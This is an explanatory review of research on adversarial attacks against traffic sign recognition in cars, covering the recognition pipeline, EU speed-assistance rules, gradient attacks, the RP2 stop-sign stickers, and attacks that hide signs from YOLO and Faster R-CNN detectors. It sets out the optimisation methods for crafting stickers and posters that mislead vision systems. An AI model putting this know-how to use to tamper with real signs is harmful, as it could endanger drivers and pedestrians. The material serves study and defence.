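# Adversarial attacks on road sign, traffic sign and image recognition in autonomous vehicles

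## How a car reads a road sign, and how the reading can be attacked

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the part of a car's software that finds and identifies traffic signs in camera images. It first reached production cars in 2008, when it could read little more than round speed limit signs. Most large car brands now offer some form of it. Current systems rely on neural networks, programs that learn to label images from many labelled examples. An attacker can make these networks give a wrong answer by making a small, carefully computed change to an image. An adversarial attack on TSR makes such a change in the street, using a sticker, a printed poster or a beam of light, so that the software misses a sign, misreads it or reports one that does not exist.

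Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on physical signs since 2017. Most of the early experiments measured the output of a neural network on its own. In a car, a wrong output on some video frames does not necessarily change what the dashboard shows or how the car moves. This depends largely on how the rest of the car's software handles a sign after the network detects it.

### From the camera to the dashboard

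Many cars use a modular system, in which separate parts handle perception, prediction, planning and control and pass results to one another. The perception module turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of signs and vehicles. The main sensor for signs is a camera behind the windscreen. *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* (Menon, 2026) places it near or behind the inside mirror.

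Suppose a car approaches a speed limit sign at 50 km/h and the sign becomes legible at 40 metres. The car covers that distance in just under three seconds, during which a camera taking 30 images a second captures about 85 frames. The software therefore gets many chances to read the sign, and the later ones are much better because the sign appears four times as wide at 10 metres as it did at 40.

Each frame goes to a detector, a network that finds objects in a whole scene and gives each a box, a label and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes one-stage detectors such as YOLO, known for speed, from two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, known for accuracy. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that may hold an object and then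 labels them.

In some designs the detector's label is final ("speed limit 30"). In others the detector only locates the sign, and the software crops the image to the detected box and passes it to a classifier, a network that gives one label to an image of a single object. The difference matters when interpreting experiments, because an ordinary sign classifier always names some sign, so an attack on it can only change the name, while an attack on a detector can also make it miss the sign.

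Tracking software then links the detections from successive frames. It can ignore a sign that appears in only one frame and keep track of a real sign that the detector briefly misses. According to Wang and colleagues, trackers typically hold a lost detection for less than three seconds. They also report that many cars on sale use spatial memorization, in which the car stores a detected sign and its location until it has passed that location.

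The software may next compare the reading with map data, which often include a speed limit for the road. It also has to work out whether the sign applies to the car. For example, a limit for an exit ramp or for lorries only should not apply to a car that stays on the main road. The software then sends the result to a display, a warning system, or the planner, which is the module that chooses the car's path and speed. A false reading on a display misinforms a driver who can still look at the road, but a false reading in the planner can make the car brake.

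An end-to-end model replaces this chain with one trained system that maps camera images to a planned path or to steering and speed. It may slow for a stop sign without producing a separate "stop sign" label, although some designs add such outputs for training or for the display. An attacker then has no list of signs to falsify. Engineers also lose the places between modules where they could add a tracking rule or a map comparison. Researchers have to judge an attack by the path the model plans, since there may be no intermediate label to check.

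### Where cars use sign reading

Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found direct evidence of camera-based sign reading at 13 of them. The exceptions were Chevrolet and Subaru, which may still have the feature. Some cars from the other 13 brands may not have it.

In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (European Parliament and Council, 2019) requires cars, vans, buses and lorries to have intelligent speed assistance, a system that tells drivers when they exceed the limit. The requirement has applied to new vehicle types since 6 July 2022 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2024. In its memorandum on the detailed rules, the European Commission (2021) cited nearly 23,000 deaths on EU roads in 2019 and called excessive speed a major threat. The system may obtain the limit from road signs and signals,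 using infrastructure signals, electronic map data or both, so the regulation does not strictly require a camera.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires every system to display the speed limit it has determined and also either warn the driver or hold the speed down. In a road test, the limit must be correct for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. The system has two seconds to register a sign after the car passes it. Drivers may switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

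These rules restrict what a false sign can do through speed assistance alone. If an attacker hides a 30 km/h sign, the display may keep showing the previous limit, and the car gives no warning. If an attacker plants a false low limit, a car with the warning function flashes and beeps or pushes back on the accelerator. A car with the speed control function slows, at no more than 3 metres per second squared, until the driver presses the accelerator harder to override it. This is a nuisance and possibly a hazard in fast traffic, but the driver keeps control throughout.

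Map data offer limited protection. A speed limit at roadworks is usually too new to be in any map, but the system is still supposed to recognise it. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021) therefore specifies recognition tests with signs whose positions are not in the car's map data at the start. A complete defence against planted signs would require the car to ignore every sign missing from the map, but manufacturers cannot design it that way.

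Reading signs correctly matters more when software controls the car. Some driver-assistance systems, including Tesla's, stop the car at stop signs, and a robotaxi has no driver to notice a misread sign.

### Why small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Write f for the classifier, x for the original image, y for its correct label and d for the change. The attacker looks for a d such that

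f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The second condition keeps the change small. ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, for instance as the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is the limit on that size. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, call this an untargeted attack because any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and requires f(x + d) = t.

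A toy classifier shows why tiny changes to an image can be enough to change its label. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a fixed weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "speed limit". With two pixels of brightness 0.9 and 0.2 and weights +1 and −1, the total is 0.7. An attacker who may change each pixel by only 0.01 can darken the first and brighten the second, but this lowers the total only to 0.68, so the label is still "stop sign".

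In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, most of the positive and negative terms cancel. Suppose the total is 50, which still means "stop sign". The attacker again changes each pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the brightness range, in the direction that lowers the total. Together, the 10,000 changes lower the total by 100, to −50, and the label flips. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the total by about 1, because its effects mostly cancel. So a network can cope well with dirt and camera noise and still fail against a computed pattern no stronger than the noise.

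Real networks are not weighted sums, but close to a given image they often behave roughly like one. The attacker defines a function g that measures how wrong the model's answer is and computes its gradient, which gives the effect on g of a slight change to each pixel. Yan and Yin derive the resulting attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇g(x)).

Each pixel moves up or down by the full budget ε, in whichever direction makes the answer worse. Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Yan and Yin describe it as the standard gradient-based attack in practice.

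The invisible version mostly fails on a road. Printers cannot reliably reproduce changes of one per cent, and distance, glare and camera noise wipe out what remains. Physical attackers therefore limit the area of the change instead of its strength, so d is zero outside a sticker and can take any printable colour inside it. They also face a harder problem, because they cannot adjust the sticker for each frame and must find one pattern that works from many distances and angles and in different light. Yan and Yin list about fifty digital attack methods and mark only two of them as physical attacks.

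### Goals, knowledge and means

A hiding attack makes a real sign or object go undetected. A car that misses a stop sign this way may enter a junction without slowing. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign or object that is not there, so the car may brake for a false stop sign in front of the traffic behind it. A misreading attack makes the system give a real sign the wrong label. This matters most for speed limits, because the car still reports a plausible sign and the driver has less reason to suspect an error.

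Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target model, including the weights needed to compute the gradient. Researchers can do this with a model they trained or downloaded. Carmakers do not publish their models, and Wang and colleagues know of no generally effective way to reverse-engineer them. The realistic alternative is a black-box transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the pattern on a model they have, called a surrogate, and uses it on the unknown one. This can work because networks trained on similar images for similar tasks tend to share some of their errors, but success is not guaranteed. Other black-box attacks send the target thousands of altered images and adjust the pattern based on its outputs. This suits an online service better than a car, because each query to a car might require another drive past the sign.

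A patch is a printed sticker that covers part of an object, and a poster covers or imitates the whole sign. Wang and colleagues treat these as the most representative and practical tools, with patches used to hide a sign and posters to make one appear. Both are cheap, but they stay in place where anyone can find them. Other attacks use light from projectors, lasers or infrared lamps. These need equipment near the road, but the attacker can switch it off and leave nothing on the sign.

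### Data sets and the per-frame success rate

The experiments repeatedly use four public data sets. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has more than 50,000 images of single German signs in 43 classes, and researchers mainly use it to train classifiers. LISA, from a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, has American signs in video frames recorded from cars. COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a general collection of photographs with labelled boxes for 80 kinds of object, including stop signs, traffic lights, cars and people, but not speed limit signs. ARTS (Automotive Repository of Traffic Signs) has American road scenes with many more types of sign. A detector trained on COCO or ARTS is a reasonable surrogate for the one in a car, but the carmaker's training images and network remain unknown.

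Experimenters usually film an attacked sign, run the model on the video and report the per-frame success rate, which is the share of frames in which the model makes the intended error. If a patch hides a stop sign in 80 of 100 frames, the rate is 80%, but that is not the probability that the car runs the sign. In the approach described earlier, an attack with a 90% rate would still let the detector find the sign in eight or nine of the 85 frames, and a tracker may need only a few. The errors also tend to cluster, because a patch that works at 30 metres may stop working at 10. The average rate doesn't show at which distances the errors occurred, which matters because a car that recognises a stop sign only at 10 metres may have too little room left to brake.

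The measured success rate also depends on which frames the experimenters count, the distances those frames are taken from, and the confidence threshold set for a detection. Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks with the original surrogate models and distances. Two came within three percentage points of their published success rates, while the third reached 84.5%, against a published 60.5%. Differences of a few points between papers probably mean little.

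System-level success is the stricter measure, because the attack must change what the whole system displays or does. Researchers need a car, or a simulation that includes the later modules, to establish it, and far fewer experiments have either.

### Vandalism and ordinary errors

In an adversarial attack, the attacker alters a sign so that people can still read it but the software cannot. Anyone can also defeat sign recognition by removing a sign or painting over it, but then human drivers cannot read it either, and someone is likely to report it. The boundary between adversarial attacks and this simpler tampering is not sharp. A strip of tape that makes one digit resemble another needs no computation, and a large, garish patch may look to a passer-by like any other sticker.

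A vehicle model must pass an official test, called type approval, before it can be sold in the EU. The Commission's requirements apply only to signs that are not even partly covered and have no significant damage, such as from vandalism. A sign with an adversarial patch will usually fall outside these conditions, so a system can meet the requirements without any resistance to attack.

Cars also misread signs when there is no attack. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre funded by insurers, found that the MG ZS showed the wrong speed limit one time in four (Hyde, 2026, *Speed limit warning fail*). Thatcham has since called for changes to how speed assistance is tested (Salisbury, 2026, *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*).

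Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove about 400 km in July 2026 with Tesla's FSD, which performs most driving tasks under the driver's supervision. *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, gives the results. The system recognised the 30 km/h signs, as its screen showed, but often displayed a limit of 50. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. Tesla did not comment to Reuters, but a study it released in September 2026 found that cars with FSD match the speed of surrounding traffic.

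If the group's account is right, the car detected the signs correctly and the error arose later. An experiment that scored only detection would have counted those signs as correctly read. The same fault could mislead a researcher testing an attack, because a car that displays 50 next to a patched 30 sign might well have displayed 50 without the patch. The researcher can separate the effect of the attack from the car's ordinary errors only by also driving past the same sign repeatedly without the patch.

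## Stickers on a stop sign: the Robust Physical Perturbations experiments

In 2017 eight researchers from four American universities stuck black and white rectangles on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 of their laboratory photographs. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) called the method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. Later papers mostly cite the work as Eykholt et al., because the version published in 2018 lists Kevin Eykholt first. RP2 is a white-box misreading attack, and researchers were still using it as a test case in 2026.

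### Why faint printed changes failed

Some digital attacks had already survived printing. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered pictures by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Inception v3, a general classifier for everyday objects, still mislabelled a large fraction of the photographs. They took the adversarial images that had fooled the classifier as files, and defined the destruction rate as the share of these that it labelled correctly after printing and photographing.

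Kurakin and colleagues tested under easier conditions than a moving car would face, though. They worked in normal indoor light with the camera pointed almost straight at the page, and their software used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten and crop the picture. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) concluded in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car would misread an adversarial stop sign only from a small range of distances, and that the attacks of the time did not disrupt detection from a moving vehicle.

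Evtimov and colleagues name several obstacles. A distant sign fills few pixels, and the classifier they trained on American signs uses images of only 32 by 32 pixels. On a stop sign 76 cm wide, each pixel covers about 2.4 cm, so finer detail in a printed pattern disappears. From 60 degrees to the side, the sign appears half as wide. Sun and shade change the colours, and the printer cannot produce every colour a screen can.

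Digital attacks usually alter the whole image, including the trees and sky behind the sign. A physical attacker cannot alter that background, which also changes as the car moves. A stop sign is also plain, so it has fewer places to hide a pattern than a busy photograph. The RP2 team therefore aimed for visible changes that a passer-by would take for fading or graffiti, rather than invisible ones.

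### From one picture to many views

RP2 builds on an ordinary targeted attack on one picture x, in which the attacker looks for the change d that minimises

J(f(x + d), t) + λ‖d‖.

J is the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier f gives to the intended label t. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The other term increases with the size of the change, and λ sets its weight.

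A pattern computed this way fits a single photograph, so RP2 replaces the single loss with an average over many views x₁ to xₙ:

(1/n) Σᵢ J(f(xᵢ + d), t).

Some of these views are real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. For the poster attacks, the researchers used 34 photographs. They made more views digitally by cropping the photographs, changing their brightness and distorting their shape.

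The general form of this averaging has the name expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, state it for any set of transformations T, such as random rotations, shifts and changes of light. For an original image x, the attacker chooses the altered image x′ that maximises

E[log P(t | T(x′)) − λ · distance(T(x′), T(x))],

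where E is the average over the random transformations. At each step the attacker draws a fresh sample of transformations and follows the average gradient.

A small example shows why the average leads to a different pattern. Suppose a sticker has two halves, A and B, and the attacker can make each half black (−1), white (+1) or grey (0). The network classifies the image as a stop sign if the score is positive. From close up, the score is 1 + 3A + B. From further away, the halves fall on different pixels of the shrunken image, which the network weights differently, and the score is 1 + A − 3B.

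An attacker who optimises the sticker only for the close view makes both halves black. This lowers the close score to 1 − 3 − 1 = −3, so the network mislabels the sign from close up, but it raises the distant score from 1, its value with a grey sticker, to 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. An attacker who minimises the average of the two scores, 1 + 2A − B, makes A black and B white. The scores are then −1 from close up and −3 from further away, so the network mislabels the sign in both views.

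This pattern is weaker in the close view than one made for that view alone. Athalye and colleagues found the same tradeoff with real networks, where a wider range of views generally required a larger change.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested its method on 1,000 images, each under 1,000 random simulated transformations, and the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. In a physical test, a classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. The patterns on both objects were computed using only simulated views. RP2 uses real photographs, which include effects that the designers of a simulation may not anticipate.

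### Keeping the change on the sign and within the printer's range

RP2 keeps changes off the background with a mask M, a grid with a 1 for each pixel where the attacker may change the sign and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying d by M erases any change outside the permitted area. An alignment function Aᵢ then tilts, shrinks or shifts the pattern to match the sign in view i, as a real sticker would tilt and shrink with the sign.

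The printability score N penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. It comes from an earlier attack on face recognition that used printed spectacle frames. For each pixel of the pattern, the attacker measures the distance from its colour to each colour on a list of printable colours, then multiplies the distances. If the pixel's colour is on the list, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero. If the printer can produce only greys of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 scores 0 and a pixel of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores.

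Put together, RP2 looks for the d that minimises

λ‖M·d‖ + N(M·d) + (1/n) Σᵢ J(f(xᵢ + Aᵢ(M·d)), t).

The researchers solve this by gradient descent.

### Where to put the stickers

The attacker has to choose the mask before computing the pattern. Evtimov and colleagues shaped one mask like the words "LOVE" and "HATE" to imitate common graffiti. With this design, the classifier gave the intended label in only 10 of 15 laboratory photographs. The team suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that matter little to the classifier.

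To find the parts that do matter, they ran the optimisation with a mask over the whole octagon and measured ‖d‖ with the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose an attacker needs to lower the stop-sign score by 10, and each unit of change lowers it by 2 at pixel P and by 1 at pixel Q. Changing P alone by 5 gives an L1 norm and an L2 norm of 5. Changing P by 4 and Q by 2 gives an L1 norm of 6 but an L2 norm of only about 4.5. An L1 penalty therefore concentrates the change on the most sensitive pixels, while an L2 penalty spreads it over many.

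The L1 pass confined the change to a few small regions. The researchers drew rectangles over these regions, used the rectangles as a new mask and ran the optimisation again with the L2 norm. For the American classifier, this produced a set of solid black and white blocks. The researchers called this design "camouflage art" and hoped people would take it for vandalism, but they did no user study.

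The team also had to adjust the stickers by hand. White areas on ordinary paper did not look fully white to the camera, so they switched to photo paper. Shrinking the images to the classifier's input size blended the white areas with the colours around them, so they made all the stickers larger than the computed pattern. The success rates were measured with the corrected stickers, and an attacker without test photographs might not know to make these corrections.

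### The laboratory and the car park

Evtimov and colleagues trained two classifiers as targets for their attacks. They trained the first on the 17 most common sign types in LISA, a dataset of American signs, and it labelled 91% of test images correctly. They trained the second on GTSRB, a dataset of German signs, but replaced its stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign to photograph. The second classifier was 95.7% accurate on test images and 99.4% accurate on the team's own 181 photographs of stop signs.

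In the laboratory tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They photographed an unaltered sign from the same positions and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had labelled the matching photograph of that sign correctly.

For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a phone on a car and filmed while driving towards the sign in a mostly empty car park, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and going no faster than 20 mph (32 km/h). A member of the team held the sign. They took every tenth frame from two videos, cropped the sign out of each and gave the crops to the classifier. The classifier correctly labelled every frame taken from the videos of the unaltered stop sign.

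| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Intended label | Laboratory photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with faint changes over the whole sign | LISA | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Stickers shaped like words | LISA | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (67%) | no result |
| Black and white rectangles | LISA | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
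| Art-like stickers computed for the second classifier | GTSRB | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

These samples are small. One photograph changes a laboratory rate by almost seven percentage points, and neighbouring video frames are too similar to count as separate trials. Still, the unaltered signs produced no errors under the same conditions, so the stickers clearly caused the wrong labels.

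The LISA classifier's confidence averaged 62% for "Speed Limit 45" on the sign with the rectangles, compared with 97% for "Stop" on a clean sign. At 1.5 metres and 45 degrees, the false label led by only 37% to 31%. A car that ignored labels below 50% would have discarded four of the 15 false readings, but it still would not have recognised a stop sign in those pictures. The GTSRB classifier's results were more clear-cut. Its confidence in "Speed Limit 80" was above 90% in eight of the 12 successes, but in two of the three failures it labelled the sign "Stop" with confidences of 75% and 90%.

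The laboratory distances are short for a road. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop even under hard braking, so recognising a stop sign at 12 metres is too late. The drive-by tests matter more because they began much further away. In those tests, the sticker attacks failed mainly within about 5 feet of the sign, too close for a correct reading to help. Evtimov and colleagues expected a car to classify a sample of frames and take a majority vote. With 28 of 33 frames wrong, the car would misread the sign, but they did not build or test such a voting system.

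### What lay outside the experiments

The researchers cropped the sign out of every image by hand, so that the crops would match the pictures they had used to compute the stickers. In a car, a detector does the cropping, and it is less exact. When the team repeated the art-sticker test with partly random crops, the stickers produced the intended label less reliably, but the classifiers still misread most of the images. The LISA classifier gave the intended label in 70% of cases and the GTSRB classifier in 60%. Counting any wrong label, the rates were 90% and 100%.

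The random crops still contained most of the sign, so the experiments could not test whether a detector would find it. Evtimov and colleagues studied detectors in separate work later in 2017. In these experiments, they did not determine whether a sticker computed on one classifier would fool an unknown one, and they did not test production cars or software that decides when to brake. Researchers tested RP2 on cars on sale only years later.

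Public accounts could easily give the impression that the experiments tested an autonomous vehicle's own system. The University of Washington Tech Policy Lab's summary, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017), describes the work as a test of whether an altered sign could make an autonomous vehicle's computer misclassify it. Further down, it explains that the researchers ran the photographs through their own road sign classifier. The experiment did show that a printed pattern can still fool a classifier from different distances and angles, which was in real doubt at the time.

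### Universal stickers and edge patches

RP2 requires a separate computation for each type of sign. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for plain black or white rectangles that would work on any sign in the same position. Within the area common to all the signs, they tried rectangles with sides of 5% to 50% of the sign's size at every position and kept the position that gave the highest average confidence in a wrong label. The attacker needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients, but collecting enough outputs from a car is impractical.

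In one test, a LISA classifier like the one used in the RP2 experiments mislabelled 16 of 18 images of stop, yield and merge signs. Each sign was tested with six colour combinations of one or two stickers. A single black sticker caused the classifier to mislabel all three signs, with confidences of 65% to 88%. The attack failed only on the yield sign, once with a single white sticker and once with two white ones.

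The evidence that the stickers are "universal" is weak, because Etim and Szefer chose the sticker positions and reported the results on the same three Street View images, one of each sign, and tested no others. The best single black sticker was large, measuring 40% by 50% of the sign. In 15 of the 16 errors, the classifier answered "pedestrian crossing" regardless of the actual sign. Etim and Szefer could not explain this. The network may default to a common label when much of the sign is hidden, since pedestrian crossings are among the most frequent signs in LISA. For safety and practical reasons, they added all the stickers digitally and did not test them on real signs.

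Another weakness of RP2 is that its blocks cover the part of the sign that drivers look at. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an edge patch, a thin ring along the sign's border that leaves the number or symbol clear. The ring has a width of 4% of the image's shorter side and covers less than a tenth of the pixels on average. A neural network generates the pattern. During its training, the researchers penalised colours and textures that stood out from the rest of the sign and averaged the attack over random rotations, sizes and brightness levels, as in expectation over transformation.

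As a digital overlay on 265 images of 53 types of sign, the edge patch had peak success rates of 80% to 92% against four classifiers. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than RP2's goal of a specific false speed limit. The researchers then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and at angles of up to 15 degrees. The classifier used to compute the patches mislabelled 78.3% of the photographs, and three other classifiers mislabelled 43% to 52%. All four labelled the unaltered prints correctly.

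The 43% to 52% result is more useful for judging a real attack, because an attacker would not have the carmaker's network. It is probably somewhat too high, since Ji and colleagues printed the samples that had transferred best in the digital tests. The test distances were also short. An A4 sheet at 1.5 metres looks about as large as a full-size stop sign at 5 or 6 metres, and the success rate was already falling as the camera moved back. Ji and colleagues did not test a full-size sign or film from a moving car. A ring this thin would be less than a pixel wide at the distances where a driver starts to brake.

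*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested the original RP2 approach on a full-size sign. The researchers fixed two printed RP2 bars to a real Speed Limit 35 sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from four distances between 76 and 458 cm. They gave the pictures to four modern classifiers, none of which had been used to compute the bars. The classifiers were right in only 6 of 16 cases, so the attack can transfer to other models, at least from less than five metres away, a question the RP2 team had left open. With the researchers' proposed defence, the same four classifiers were right in 12 cases.

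## From classifiers to detectors: the dispute over whether a moving car can be fooled

The RP2 stickers had fooled only classifiers that were given hand-cropped images of signs. From July 2017, several research groups argued over whether any printed pattern could fool a detector as a car approaches and the sign grows and shifts in its camera image.

### The argument from distance

Lu and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, opened the dispute the same month the RP2 paper appeared. They argued that an altered stop sign poses little danger because a car sees it from many distances. A pattern might fool the detector at one distance, but the car would recognise the sign at the others, so a running majority vote over the frames would be correct.

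To test this, they took 100 photographs of stop signs from a car and made three altered versions of each to fool YOLO, a one-stage detector trained on COCO. They used the fast gradient sign method, a version that repeats it in small steps, and L-BFGS, which searches for a small change that still fools the detector. They cropped the signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The last two columns below give the detection rate for the altered prints divided by the rate for clean prints at the same distance.

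| Print | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Relative to clean, 0.5 m | Relative to clean, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% | 88% | 104% |
| Repeated small steps | 29% | 27% | 45% | 96% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 52% | 118% |

For the attack with repeated small steps, YOLO detected altered signs 45% as often as clean ones at half a metre and 96% as often at 1.5 metres. Its detection rate for the altered signs barely changed, from 29% at half a metre to 27% at 1.5 metres. The ratio rose because YOLO also missed most of the clean signs at the longer distance, so the result at 1.5 metres rests on the 28 or so clean prints it could detect at all.

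One attack instead became more effective with distance. Lu and colleagues also computed patterns against a sign classifier and showed the prints to YOLO. With the fast gradient sign method, the relative detection rate fell from 70% at half a metre to 23% at 1.5 metres. They explained that these patterns were coarser, so the camera could still resolve them from further away, and concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance. This part of the test used only 30 signs, but the results already suggested that an attacker could keep a pattern effective from further away by making it coarser.

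The group also fixed poster-size prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it in a Lincoln MKZ with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered prints. In one run it classified the sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the rest. The system processed only two frames a second, or one every four metres at 30 km/h, so each approach gave few chances to observe a failure.

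Lu and colleagues acknowledged that much of their attack on the YOLO detector was directed at outputs that don't affect whether it reports a stop sign, because the attack pushed every number in YOLO's output towards zero, including the box coordinates. An attack that targeted only the stop-sign scores might work better.

Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post from OpenAI. Athalye agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile: enlarging one by 0.2% was enough to restore the correct label. But Athalye then computed the change over many random sizes and rotations at once, the averaging over views described in the previous section. With this change, a picture of a cat kept the label "desktop computer" throughout. The result showed that sensitivity to distance is not inherent in adversarial examples, but the target was a classifier given digital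 images, so it remained unclear whether detectors could be fooled in the same way.

### The RP2 signs in front of two detectors

By October the RP2 team had published its stickers and posters. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), the Illinois group, ran YOLO and the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN on the photographs and drive-by videos from the RP2 experiments. Both detectors found the stop sign in all the photographs shown in the RP2 paper, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. The RP2 team then supplied the videos at full resolution, and the detectors did well on those too. Lu and colleagues gave no frame counts because they thought the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

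However, this was a transfer test. The RP2 team had computed the patterns for two small classifiers, so the signs may have failed because YOLO and Faster R-CNN were different networks. On the published evidence, Lu and colleagues were right that nobody had yet produced a physical example that fooled a detector, and they didn't claim that detectors were immune.

They also gave reasons why success against a classifier might not carry over:

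- A close crop, resized to a standard size, always shows the sign filling the picture. This removes most of the effect of distance and some of the effect of angle, which are the very things a roadside pattern has to survive.
- The RP2 classifiers' small images gave an attacker few pixels to change. Lu and colleagues estimated that each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many.
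- A detector's own crop is inexact. A common scoring rule accepts a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. The pattern therefore has to work wherever the sign happens to sit inside the box.
- A detector also sees what surrounds the sign. In the July experiment, YOLO found 30% of the clean signs in the full photographs but only 11% after the researchers cropped the background away.

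### How to hide a sign from every box

The following year, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked the YOLO v2 detector in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. YOLO v2 divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 per frame. Each box has 85 numbers. Four give its position and size, one gives the confidence that it contains any object, and the rest give the probabilities of the 80 kinds of object in COCO. The software multiplies the confidence by the highest of these probabilities and discards the box if the product is below a threshold. It then removes boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one.

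A hiding attack has to push the stop-sign score of every box below the threshold, because the detector reports the sign if even one box stays above it. Suppose three boxes around a sign have scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.25. If an attacker lowers only the highest score, to 0.1, the detector still reports a stop sign with a score of 0.6.

The attacker therefore minimises the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the picture:

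J(x) = max over all boxes b of P(stop sign in b, given x).

At each step the optimisation lowers the highest box score, until no box scores above the threshold. Lowering the average score would be less reliable. Scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5 have the same average as three scores of 0.2, but the first set still contains a detection.

As in RP2, the attacker averages J over many views of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues, most of whom had worked on RP2, had to widen the range of views because their first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, where the prediction came from other grid cells. They solved this by placing and rotating the sign at random in each round of the optimisation.

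They also replaced the penalty on the size of the change with one on its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the new penalty favours broader patches. The old penalty had produced speckled patterns that lost their effect as the camera moved away, and the new one produced patterns that worked from farther away.

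An appearing attack needs a different loss, because there is no detection to suppress. Eykholt and colleagues first raised the confidence that some box contains an object. Once that confidence passed 0.2, they raised the probability that the object is a stop sign.

### The sceptics' own attack

The Illinois group itself produced one of the first working attacks on a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the sign's eight corners by hand in every frame so that they could map one pattern onto all the views. They then adjusted the pattern to minimise the highest stop-sign score in each frame, averaged over the frames from 12 of the videos.

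Faster R-CNN found the sign in all 260 unaltered images, but in only 12 of 260 when their three patterns were overlaid digitally. The images included the training frames. The two milder patterns had little effect when printed and fixed to a real sign. Faster R-CNN found those signs in 65% and 43% of the frames from a passing car, compared with 58% and 48% for a clean sign nearby. The third pattern, which changed the sign drastically, cut the rate to 37%, compared with 74% for the clean sign. The clean sign was also smaller, 20 inches across instead of 30, so the comparison if anything understates the effect.

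These averages hide large differences between backgrounds. In front of trees, the detector detected a bright print of the third pattern in only 1 of 35 frames, and the clean sign in 29. Against the sky at close range, it detected the same print in 22 of 24 frames. Lu and colleagues suspected that poor contrast with the trees had helped hide the print. A sticker-sized pattern sometimes hid distant signs in digital tests but failed at medium and close range. They suggested that the detector's search for its own box acts as a natural defence that only large changes overcome.

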